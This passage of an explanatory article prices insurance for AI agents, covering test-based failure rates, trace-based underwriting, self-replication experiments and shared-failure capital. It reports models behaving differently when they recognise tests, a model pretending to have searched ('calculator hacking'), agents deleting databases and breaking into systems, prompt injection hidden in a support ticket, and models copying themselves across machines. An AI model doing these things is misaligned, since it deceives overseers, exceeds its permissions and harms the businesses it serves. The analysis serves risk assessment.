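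To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would start with records of past incidents. Public databases rarely give costs in dollars, so insurers would mostly need their own claims files. They could also use data on incidents that didn't involve AI, since a data breach or a defamatory statement costs much the same whether a person or an agent caused it. That assumption seems reasonable for a single bad statement but is less safe for actions, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, as PocketOS's agent did.

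Insurers usually estimate exposure from revenue or company size, but these are poor guides to agent risk. One company may use an agent to summarize a few documents, while another with the same revenue has agents answering all its customers. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure usage directly, such as by counting calls to the AI model, much as some motor insurers record how far and how well a customer drives. An insurer that charged by usage would price how much a company uses agents as well as how carefully it uses them.

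The system specification factor adjusts the price for how the company has set up its agent. An insurer would ask whether the agent carries out actions or only recommends them, how much a person oversees it, and how well it resists hidden instructions from attackers. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, whose premiums can differ by about 40% depending on engineering reports, and to cyber insurers' discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Zhu (2026), writing from outside the insurance industry, similarly argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the price should depend more on the agent's permissions, such as the authority to move money or change live systems, than the traditional focus on revenue allows. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, go further and suggest charging for a degree of agency measured inside the model, but they haven't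 tested the idea.

This factor can easily count the same safeguard twice. If the software company's agent asks a person before deleting anything, and the insurer tests it with that safeguard on, the measured failure rate already reflects the safeguard. A further 25% discount for it would make the premium too low. The factor should cover only what the tests don't measure, such as how quickly staff respond when something goes wrong.

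The sector factor raises the price where mistakes cost more. An agent in financial services can cause regulatory penalties and market losses that the same agent wouldn't cause when managing a shop's inventory. The insurer also has to check that its severity estimate doesn't already include this difference. The accumulation loading covers the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, and Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain factor.

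Suppose the insurer sets the system specification factor at 0.9 because the safeguards are good, the sector factor at 1.2 and the accumulation loading at 1.1. Together these raise the $80,000 to about $95,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $95,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $105,600. But the formula, which is presented as schematic, has no term for expenses. If commission, staff and claims handling took 30% of the premium, as in the earlier cyber example, the divisor would be 0.6 and the premium about $158,400. That is an increase of 50%, compared with 20% for the largest of the three adjustments.

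### Test results in place of claims history

Insurers normally estimate probability from years of claims. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for agents, even once claims accumulate, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. A table of past claims would also average over companies whose agents run on the same model but have very different safeguards.

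They propose two kinds of test instead. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent ordinary work and count how often it fails, which gives the frequency. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent do as much harm as possible, which gives an upper bound on severity. To evaluate the software company's agent, testers might give it thousands of routine maintenance requests on copies of customers' databases. A red team might hide an instruction in a support ticket and see whether the agent deletes one customer's records or everyone's.

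Measuring the rate of rare failures takes many tests. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a standard result that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses for software. To show that the rate is no higher than 4 in 100,000, the insurer would need 75,000 tests without a failure, which is more than four months of the agent's normal work.

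Ruling out a much larger error takes fewer tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how far a series of tests without a failure should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. By that formula, about 6,400 such tests would multiply the odds that the rate is 4 in 100,000 rather than 40 in 100,000 by ten. Passing all 520 prompts in a well-known safety benchmark would raise those odds by only about a fifth. An insurer could afford thousands of automated tests for a large client, though perhaps not for a small one.

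These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. The best evidence on this comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared the counts with the model's behavior after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

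The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, and they think engineers can fix those differences. The forecasts they checked this way covered only chat replies, whereas an agent's actions also depend on files, databases and other systems that are harder to simulate. In a separate experiment, they used about 120,000 logs of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent and had another model imitate the responses of those systems. When that model could consult the original logs and code, among other aids, a model asked to distinguish real runs from simulated ones did little better than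 chance.

Traditional tests are even less realistic. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use. It recognized at least 98.9% of the test runs in every traditional category, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If an agent is more careful when it recognizes a test, an insurer that bases its price on test results will undercharge.

The same study partly supports using past experience. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, which was more accurate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate for 8. So an insurer might rely on past rates while a client's system stays much the same, and pay for new tests when the client changes the model.

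Tests also can't measure what share of destructive actions become claims. That share, put here at 1 in 10, depends on the company's backups, its customers' reactions and the wording of the policy. If it were actually 2 in 10, the expected loss would double, even if the tests had counted destructive actions perfectly. Estimating the share requires data on claims, or at least records of near misses.

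The case for using red teaming to set an upper limit on severity is weaker. Testers who make the agent delete every customer's records prove that such a loss is possible, but if they fail, a better attacker or an unusual accident might still cause it. Kaur, who works at a security testing company, shows that a failed attack can be strong evidence of safety, but only if the same attack would usually succeed against an unsafe system and rarely against a safe one. The agent's permissions limit severity more reliably. If its login works for only one customer's database at a time, a single command can't delete the others. The policy limit caps what the insurer pays, but not what the company loses.

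### Pricing each task from its log

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price individual tasks with a method they call trace-economic underwriting. They reject a single price for everyone who uses a model because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial workflow. Their pricing unit is one customer, one task and the trace, which is the log of the agent's messages and the tools it used.

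Fixed rules turn each log into an expected loss in three steps:

1. The rules sort every action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money.
2. They score each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened in the task, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
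3. They combine the scores into one for the whole task, convert that into a probability of failure, and apply the customer's assets, deductible and limit.

The task score gives a weight of 60% to the average action and 40% to the riskiest fifth of actions, so one dangerous command among many harmless ones still raises the price. The premium is:

P = (1 + θ)E[L] + λCVaR95(L)

E[L] is the expected insured loss, and θ (theta) is a percentage added to it. CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. λ (lambda) is the share of CVaR95 that the insurer adds, mainly to pay for the capital it holds against bad years.

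In one example from the paper, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. Nearly all the risk comes from the database update, which the agent makes without a trial run. Under the rules, the estimated chance of failure is 22.1%, with $29,200 at stake. The expected loss is $6,453, and the CVaR95 is about $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324.

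Few companies would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task. They would have someone check the update first. The insurer or the company can use the same score to stop the agent for review before it runs the command. Xu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 real logs of coding agents. Reviewing the 18.8% of tasks where a check was worth its cost reduced CVaR95 by 72%, while charging a more accurate premium without review left it unchanged.

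### How good is the evidence for trace-based prices?

The main pricing test used 25,000 simulated tasks from four kinds of customer. A flat price, the same for everyone using a given model, was off from the correct figure by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Under the flat price, customers with low-risk document and web work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while those with financial work underpaid by up to $55,000. A further simulation showed adverse selection, as the low-risk customers left and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the financial ones.

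The "correct figure" in this test is a simulated expected loss, not an actual insurance claim. The researchers' simulator calculated it for each task by multiplying a hidden probability of failure by an assumed average cost. The simulator also used that hidden probability, with some random noise, to generate the logs, so the result shows that the method can recover a number already built into the data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed costs come from public incidents rather than insurers' claims, and they present the results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

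The flat price is also easy to improve on because it doesn't take the customer into account, whereas cyber insurers already ask about a client's business and security. A fairer test is how much the logs improve on a price based on the customer and the type of task.

The simulated tasks are also far riskier than the software company's. A simulated financial task causes a loss 15% of the time, at an average cost of about $501,000. An error of $569 is small on that scale, but the software company's expected loss is 40 cents a task. The method might still reduce pricing errors by 97% for work like the software company's, but the experiment doesn't test that.

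Xu and colleagues also report that a second expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. The rules had assigned these labels to real coding logs to record things such as how risky a task was and whether someone should have reviewed it. The expert checked a sheet that already contained suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely than starting from a blank sheet. The explanation of the loss received a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. The review suggests that the rules are sensible, but it can't show that the dollar amounts are right.

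The strongest independent check used 5,000 real logs with known outcomes. The risk model had an AUC of 0.637, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen failed task higher than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools reached 0.676, so the logs may not contain much more information that helps predict failure. The combined task score alone reached only 0.548. Converting that score into a probability can't change how tasks rank, so the risk model presumably also uses other features of the logs.

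Failure here means the agent didn't solve a programming problem, which seldom leads to a claim. The score might be better at predicting destructive actions, since it gives the most weight to irreversibility and the known database losses all involved irreversible commands. But its modest ability to predict failed programming tasks is weak support for charging one customer several times as much as another.

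Better information about tasks also doesn't settle how much to add to premiums for bad years, because a larger addition makes an insurer more likely to cover its costs but can leave fewer tasks worth insuring. In the paper's simulations, premiums without the CVaR term covered a period's claims and costs in only a few percent of portfolios. That share rose to 23.8% when λ, the weight on the term, was 0.3 and to 79.8% when it was 1. Without any reviews, the share of simulated tasks worth insuring fell from 100% with λ at zero to 78.7% at 0.3 and 51.5% at 1.

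### Why the agent's role matters

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent with a defined role but not an unrestricted one. A role fixes the type of task, limits the agent's permissions and produces logs that an insurer can compare. An agent that only reconciles invoices does roughly the same thing thousands of times. An unrestricted agent might reconcile invoices one day and rewrite the company's payroll software the next, so its record on invoices would be little help in estimating the risk of the payroll work.

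The paper supports this with a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs before logs improve its prices. The number grows roughly in line with:

B⁴R⁴d ÷ Δ²

B is the largest possible insured loss, R limits the size of the measurements taken from each log, d is the number of measurements, and Δ is how much the extra information could improve the price. A role limits d to at most the number of features recorded per step times the maximum number of steps. With 5 features and at most 40 steps, d is at most 200. Doubling the permitted steps would double the number of tasks needed. Doubling the largest possible loss, with everything else unchanged, would multiply that number by 16, so a low policy limit also keeps it down.

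The theorem gives an amount of data that is enough under certain assumptions, including that tasks are independent and come from the same unchanging source. A model update would break the second assumption even for an agent with a narrow role. The theorem does not prove that unrestricted agents are impossible to price, and Xu and colleagues accept that a statistician could compress such an agent's logs into a manageable number of features. They object that a customer couldn't tell which activities the premium covers, and a claims adjuster couldn't check why a task received its price.

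This practical argument is more convincing than the mathematical one. Insurers already cover people who could in principle do anything, by naming the covered work in the policy. An accounting firm's professional liability policy covers accounting services, not anything else its staff might do. The same approach could work for agents if the company uses permissions to limit each agent to its role. PocketOS's agent had a routine programming task but far wider access, so an insurer that based its price on the task description would have missed most of the risk.

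The restriction excludes some of the agents that worry insurers most. Xu and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for open-ended exploration, for systems that improve themselves and for agents that create new goals while working. The method would probably not have produced a usable price for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### A worked premium and a tenfold error

The software company's agent has a defined role, so the insurer can apply the premium formula to a full year of the agent's tasks. The insurer first needs CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of years. If claims arrive independently at an average of 0.8 a year, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The company then has a 45% chance of no claims in a year, 36% of one, 14% of two and just under 5% of three or more. The worst 5% of years average about 3.16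 claims, so at $100,000 per claim, CVaR95 is about $316,000.

With θ at 0.25 and λ at 0.05, the premium is 1.25 × $80,000 + 0.05 × $316,000, or about $115,800. The table shows how the premium changes if the true rate of destructive actions is a tenth of, or ten times, the test estimate, an error within the range that Williams and colleagues found.

| Destructive actions per 100,000 tasks | Expected claims a year | Expected insured loss | CVaR95 | Premium |
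|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | $8,000 | $106,000 | $15,300 |
| 4 (the test result) | 0.8 | $80,000 | $316,000 | $115,800 |
| 40 | 8 | $800,000 | $1,432,000 | $1,071,600 |

If the true rate is 40 and the insurer charges $115,800, it can expect to lose about $684,000 a year on this policy, before expenses. It would need the loadings from about 19 correctly priced policies to cover that loss. Overcharging other companies doesn't balance this out, because a company that should pay $15,300 is likely to refuse a quote of $115,800, leaving the insurer with the customers it has undercharged.

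An insurer would discover the costly error quickly, because at the higher rate the company has a 99% chance of making at least three claims in the first year, compared with 5% if the test was right. The opposite error would take much longer to discover. Even at the tested rate, nearly half of all years have no claims, so the insurer would need four years without a claim before it had good reason to think the rate was lower. By then the company would probably have replaced the agent.

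Errors smaller than tenfold also matter. If the insurer ran 100,000 realistic tests and saw four destructive actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 per 100,000, which corresponds to premiums from about $32,000 to $277,000.

A cap on total payments in a year protects the insurer better than a larger loading does. With a cap of $400,000, the insurer's expected loss at the higher rate falls from $800,000 to about $394,000. At the tested rate, the cap reduces the expected loss by less than $200, so the insurer could add it with almost no change in the premium. But if the agent turned out to be much worse than expected, the company would bear the losses above the cap.

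The choice of λ also greatly affects the premium, and no test can settle it. With θ at 0.05 and λ at 0.3, the values in the paper's database example, the same company would pay about $179,000. Raising λ to 1 would increase that to about $400,000. The right value depends on what else the insurer covers, because the $316,000 figure describes this company alone. If the insurer had 1,000 such clients with independent losses, the worst 5% of years would cost it about $86,000 per client, close to the expected $80,000, and a small λ would be enough. If the clients' agents all ran on one model that could fail for all of them at once, pooling would offer much less protection, and a λ of 0.05 could be far too low.

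## Pricing agents that copy themselves or fail together

An agent could cause losses for many of an insurer's clients at once by copying itself from one client's machines to another's. To price this risk, the insurer has to estimate how many new copies each copy makes. Clients could also suffer losses together if they all rely on one model or tool that fails. To price that risk, the insurer has to know how many clients rely on the same model or tool and how often it fails.

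### What replication tests have found

The longest series of tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations of skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, on which the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time and two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

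Those scores are for separate tasks, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions.

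In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research told models to break into a weakly defended machine and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

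These four models installed Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download, instead of copying themselves. They run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the most successful did so in 33% of runs. All these figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which the largest Qwen model did 62% of the time in the first round. The open-weight results matter more to an insurer than the 81%, because no developer can switch off a downloaded model.

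Some copies went on to make further copies. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, its copies in 9% at the second, and their copies in 6% at the third. Each step used a different kind of weakness, so the decline doesn't prove that later copies were less capable. In a separate run, a smaller Qwen model passed through machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. That run shows that such a chain is possible, but an insurer can't estimate from a single run how often one would succeed.

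The tests also left out much that would slow an agent down. Each target had one deliberate weakness and none of the usual layers of defence, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The copies needed powerful graphics processors, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable.

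Two later tests weaken these objections but don't remove them. In October, Anthropic studied whether small open-weight models could spread across household devices. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, its researchers ran one copy of a Google model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran slowly but didn't need a data center. In a separate test on a simulated network of eight machines, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached every machine in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

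Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. He is right that the experiment provides little evidence about breaking in. It is better evidence about what happens on unsecured devices, which include many cheap gadgets. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about open ones.

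In December, AISI tested models on a much harder target, a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test also didn't require the models to copy themselves. OpenAI can monitor and shut off these closed models, and none of these tests found the same skill in a model that anyone can download.

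Moody's doesn't expect fully autonomous, self-adapting malware for another three to five years, according to Recamara, though it also sees early indications of autonomous attacks. The May tests have largely made this forecast outdated if it refers to laboratory demonstrations, but the 2026 evidence doesn't contradict it if it refers to malware that criminals use and that survives against real defenders. Insurers mostly sell one-year policies, so they could raise prices before a threat three years away arrived. But they couldn't reprice policies already in force if it arrived early, and the 2026 results make it hard to justify assuming that next year's probability is zero.

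### How far one copy spreads

Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If R is 0.5, one copy leads on average to half a copy in the next generation, a quarter of a copy in the one after that, and so on. Counting the first copy, the average total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99.

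R is the number of machines each copy tries to enter multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it is different from the success rate in a test. At a 9% success rate, 10 attempts per copy give an R of 0.9 and a total of 10 copies. With 11 attempts, R is 0.99 and the total is 100. With 12, R is 1.08 and the total grows without limit.

In practice the spread stops when it runs out of vulnerable systems, if nobody stops it earlier. Let z be the share of vulnerable systems that a copy eventually reaches. Each system then receives Rz successful attempts on average. If they land at random, the chance that a particular system receives none is exp(−Rz). The systems that receive none are the ones that escape, so 1 − z = exp(−Rz), or:

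z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Trial and error gives a share reached of about 14% when R is 1.08, 31% when R is 1.2, and 58% when R is 1.5.

Even when R is above 1, the first copy can fail to spread because someone may remove it before it copies itself. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a single copy starts a large outbreak is also z. With R at 1.5, 42% of releases would end after reaching a few machines, and the other 58% would reach more than half of all vulnerable systems. An insurer that had seen only two or three small outbreaks therefore couldn't conclude that R was below 1.

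Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 vulnerable systems and pays $20,000 for each one that a copy of an agent reaches. Assume a 5% chance each year that one copy gets loose among them.

| R | Chance that the spread takes off | Systems reached if it does | Average systems reached per release | Expected insured loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 2 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | None | – | 10 | $10,000 |
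| 1.1 | 18% | 17,600 | 3,100 | $3.1 million |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58,300 | 34,000 | $34 million |

When R rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the expected loss per system rises from 10 cents to $31, a factor of about 310. For the software company's database agent, a tenfold error in the failure rate changed the premium by a factor of about nine. Here, an error of about a fifth in R has a much larger effect because it moves R across 1.

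No test so far has measured R nearly that accurately. The 9% success rate at Palisade's second step is based on 10 successes in 114 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. At 10 attempts per copy, R could then be between 0.5 and 1.5, the whole range of the table. Narrowing the success rate to within one percentage point would take about 3,100 runs. The insurer would still have to guess how many machines a copy would try and whether they resembled those in the test.

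R may also change as the agent spreads. Palisade's success rates fell at each step. But Nolan reports that in Anthropic's tests, where small models left notes for later copies, performance on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An insurer that measured only the first generation would have underestimated later performance.

### What lowers R

R depends on how long a copy survives, how many of the machines it tries are suitable, and how often it gets into the suitable ones. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days before companies detect an intruder. A copy that tried one machine an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts. Suppose 4% of those machines are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, and 9% of attempts on them succeed. R is then 240 × 0.04 × 0.09, or about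 0.86.

Detecting copies after 5 days instead of 10 would halve R to 0.43 and reduce the average total from about seven copies to fewer than two. Patching half of the vulnerable machines would have the same effect. But if developers released a smaller model that could run on twice as many machines, R would rise to about 1.7, and a spread that took off would reach about 70% of vulnerable systems. The insurer's risk could therefore change sharply during a policy year, even if none of its clients changed anything.

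A company that patches its servers protects itself and also removes a place from which copies could attack others. If R is 1.5, patching a third of the vulnerable systems at random brings it down to 1. A discount based only on the company's own expected loss would leave out the benefit to others.

Computing power is a less dependable barrier. Palisade's largest Qwen model needed about 119 gigabytes of storage and two costly processors, which rules out most machines. Small models can run on far more devices, but one that needs 15 TV boxes has to take over 15 devices to make one new working copy. For closed models, the developer can cut off access. AISI's median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so price alone would hardly deter a criminal. An open-weight agent running on other people's machines would have no such cost.

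Whether any of these defenses act in time depends on how fast the agent copies itself. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which implies that the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. Anthropic expects an agent built on small models to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about 41 days to reach 13,000 copies. Software companies can often issue a patch in that time, though many owners of TV boxes would never install it. Anthropic therefore expects such an agent to spread slowly but to be hard to remove.

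### The worms of 2017 and the models insurers built

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and insurers can learn from two large ones. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days in May 2017. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many companies hadn't installed it. The spread slowed sharply after a security researcher registered a web address that happened to work as an off switch.

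NotPetya followed in June 2017. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, about two-thirds of worldwide cyber premiums in 2025. Insurers paid only part of it. The drugmaker Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies.

These events are better evidence of how large a loss could be than of how often one will occur. Both worms exploited the same flaw, so an insurer might reasonably count them as one event in ten years. That is consistent with a true rate from about 0.003 to more than 0.5 events a year. The 2017 worms also carried fixed instructions, so one patch closed the same route to every copy. An AI agent could look for a different weakness on each machine, so defenders would have to find and close many routes.

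Actuaries have built more detailed models of this kind of spread. In *Pricing of Cyber Insurance Contracts in a Network Model* (2018), Fahrenwaldt, Weber and Weske model an infection spreading through a network of companies. Companies can recover and be infected again, which the formula for z doesn't allow. In their model, the shape of the network has a large effect on the price.

To see why the shape matters, suppose 99 of every 100 companies pass on half a copy each, on average, and the hundredth is an IT provider from which an agent can reach 60 clients. The overall average, R, is (0.99 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 60), or about 1.1. An insurer that studied only ordinary companies would estimate R at 0.5 and wrongly conclude that any outbreak would soon die out.

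Hillairet and Lopez, in *Propagation of Cyber Incidents in an Insurance Portfolio* (2021), also model the insurer's response. They use an epidemic model to describe a worldwide outbreak, estimate how it affects one insurer's clients, and study how countermeasures limit the damage. One of their simulations imitates the WannaCry attack. In such a model, the timing of claims matters as well as the total, because many policies pay for emergency help and specialists can't assist thousands of companies on the same day. Companies that wait longer for help lose more profit, so each claim costs more when many companies claim at once.

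These models are useful mainly for testing which assumptions affect the price most. They can't supply the missing numbers for AI agents. They were designed for infections whose behavior stays roughly the same, whereas an agent's success rate could change with each new AI model.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus et al., 2023) distinguishes losses that spread through connections from losses that many companies suffer because they share a weakness. NotPetya involved both. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that many of them used, then spread by itself inside their networks.

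### When clients share a point of failure

A shared failure, such as a faulty update from the developer, reaches everyone who uses the model at about the same time. It doesn't need to spread, so the loss depends not on R but on how many clients use the model, what they use it for, and how long the developer takes to fix the fault. The developer can end the event with one repair, which isn't possible when copies are running on thousands of unrelated machines.

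According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. An insurer can therefore cover companies in different countries and industries that mostly depend on the same few models. Switching providers doesn't always help, because agents built on different models can share a software tool, a data source or a library of code. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk to insurers, warn that AI-assisted programming could spread the same libraries, and therefore the same vulnerabilities, through much of the economy.

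A model can also become unavailable without any technical fault. Laux and colleagues describe how the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, after three days on the market, and how the model returned on July 1. A company that had built its customer service around the model could have lost business for weeks. It is unclear whether a policy would cover the loss, since a trigger such as "system failure" doesn't clearly include a government order.

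Pooling can't remove the risk of a shared failure. Xu and colleagues show this with a portfolio that has ordinary years and, with probability q, a year in which a common shock strikes. As the number of policies grows, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss per policy approaches:

q(1 − q) × (S − I)²

S is the average loss per policy in a shock year, and I is the average in an ordinary year. The formula doesn't include the number of policies, so selling more of them doesn't reduce this part of the risk.

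Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $2 million loss. The expected loss from these independent events is $20,000 per policy. The standard deviation is about $199,000 for one policy, but only about $2,000 for the average loss across the portfolio. There is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update makes a quarter of the policyholders lose $2 million each. That shock adds $500,000 to the average loss in the year it happens. Its standard deviation is about $49,750 per policy, whether the insurer sells 10,000 policies or a million.

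### What it costs to be ready

The faulty update would cost the insurer 2,500 × $2 million, or $5 billion. Since it has a 1% chance of happening, it adds $50 million a year to expected losses. That is $5,000 per policy, a modest addition to the $20,000 of independent losses.

But the insurer can't pay $5 billion in claims from $50 million a year, so it has to hold capital or buy reinsurance. If investors want 10% a year for putting $5 billion at risk, the capital costs $500 million a year, or $50,000 per policy. The price before expenses is therefore $75,000, two-thirds of which pays for capital that the insurer expects to need in only one year out of 100.

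| Chance of the shock each year | Independent expected loss | Expected loss from the shock | Cost of capital | Price before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $500 | $50,000 | $70,500 |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 | $72,500 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $95,000 |

The price rises by only about a third when the probability rises fifty-fold. An insurer that holds the full $5 billion needs a good estimate of the size of the shock, because that sets the capital, but a rough estimate of the probability is enough. If the update struck half of the policyholders instead of a quarter, the capital would double to $10 billion and the price at a 1% probability would rise to $130,000.

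The estimated probability of the shock matters much more if it determines whether the insurer has to hold capital for it. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that put the chance of the shock at 0.1% could leave it out of that calculation and charge about $20,500. One that put it at 1% would have to include it and charge $75,000. Customers would choose the first insurer, so competition would favor the insurer with the most optimistic model, which might be unable to pay its customers if the shock came.

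Spreading the capital over unrelated risks lowers the price. Suppose a large reinsurer covers this shock and four others of the same size, such as hurricanes and earthquakes in different regions, each with a 1% chance a year. The chance that two happen in the same year is about 0.1%, so the same $5 billion can back all five. Each risk then bears a fifth of the cost of that capital, and the price of the agent policy falls to $35,000.

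The other four risks must be unrelated to AI. One faulty model could cause claims on cyber, professional liability and property policies, which an insurer might assume diversify one another. Laux and colleagues similarly argue that insurers have to treat AI as a risk across many lines of business.

Spreading clients among model providers can also help. If 7,500 policyholders depend on one model, a fault that costs each of them $2 million causes a $15 billion loss. If they divide equally among three models with independent faults, the expected loss is the same, but each fault costs $5 billion, and two in one year would be very rare. The insurer could offer a discount to clients who use the less common models. But some clients might then choose a less reliable model, and a flaw in a tool that all three providers share would still cause the $15 billion loss.

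Lower limits reduce the capital more reliably. With a limit of $500,000 per policy, the shock would cost $1.25 billion and the capital charge would fall from $50,000 to $12,500. Clients would bear the rest of their losses. Trout and colleagues go further and recommend that insurers exclude accumulation risks they can't currently insure, such as failures of model providers. In this example, the exclusion would bring the price back to $20,000 but remove cover for the loss that could bankrupt many clients at once.

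### Why catastrophe models don't yet give a probability

Insurers estimate their largest possible losses with catastrophe models, which simulate rare events across all the policies they have sold. A model starts with a list of events and a yearly probability for each. For every event, it calculates which policyholders suffer a loss and how much they lose, then applies their deductibles and limits. Repeating this over many simulated years shows how often total claims exceed a given amount, such as $1 billion. Catastrophe models for AI have almost no record of past events comparable to the long record of storms used in hurricane models.

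CyberCube's framework attempts to list the events. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six types: legal disputes over how a model was built or what it produces, wrong information, bad automated decisions, physical accidents, attacks that use AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. They name the supply chain as a main source of accumulation, since a failure there could affect every user of a model. They also note that an AI-enabled worm could hit many organizations at once, while most deepfake frauds target one company at a time.

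The framework gives no probabilities or dollar losses, so an insurer can use it to check for gaps but not to set a price. Its categories may also be hard to apply. CyberCube classifies worms as attacks and the Hugging Face breach as an automated decision, so an agent that left a test environment and then copied itself would belong to both categories. A modeler who gave each category its own probability could count that event twice or omit it.

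Another obstacle is finding out how clients use AI. Laux and colleagues say that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. If Claude failed for a day, a company that uses it to draft marketing emails would barely notice, but one that uses it to approve payments might be unable to pay its suppliers. A catastrophe model that treated the two companies alike could badly misestimate the total loss, even if it counted the affected clients correctly.

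### What catastrophe bonds say about the price

Catastrophe bonds offer some evidence of what investors charge for tail risk, the risk of rare losses far larger than usual. Investors in these bonds risk losing their money, and in return they receive a yearly payment above the return on cash, called the spread. The first cyber catastrophe bonds open to a broad range of investors, sold in late 2023, paid spreads of roughly 9% to 13%.

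The 10% cost of capital in the example is close to that range. The insurer charges $55,000 per policy for the shock, which buys $500,000 of protection. That is equivalent to an 11% spread, of which one percentage point pays for the expected loss and ten for the capital.

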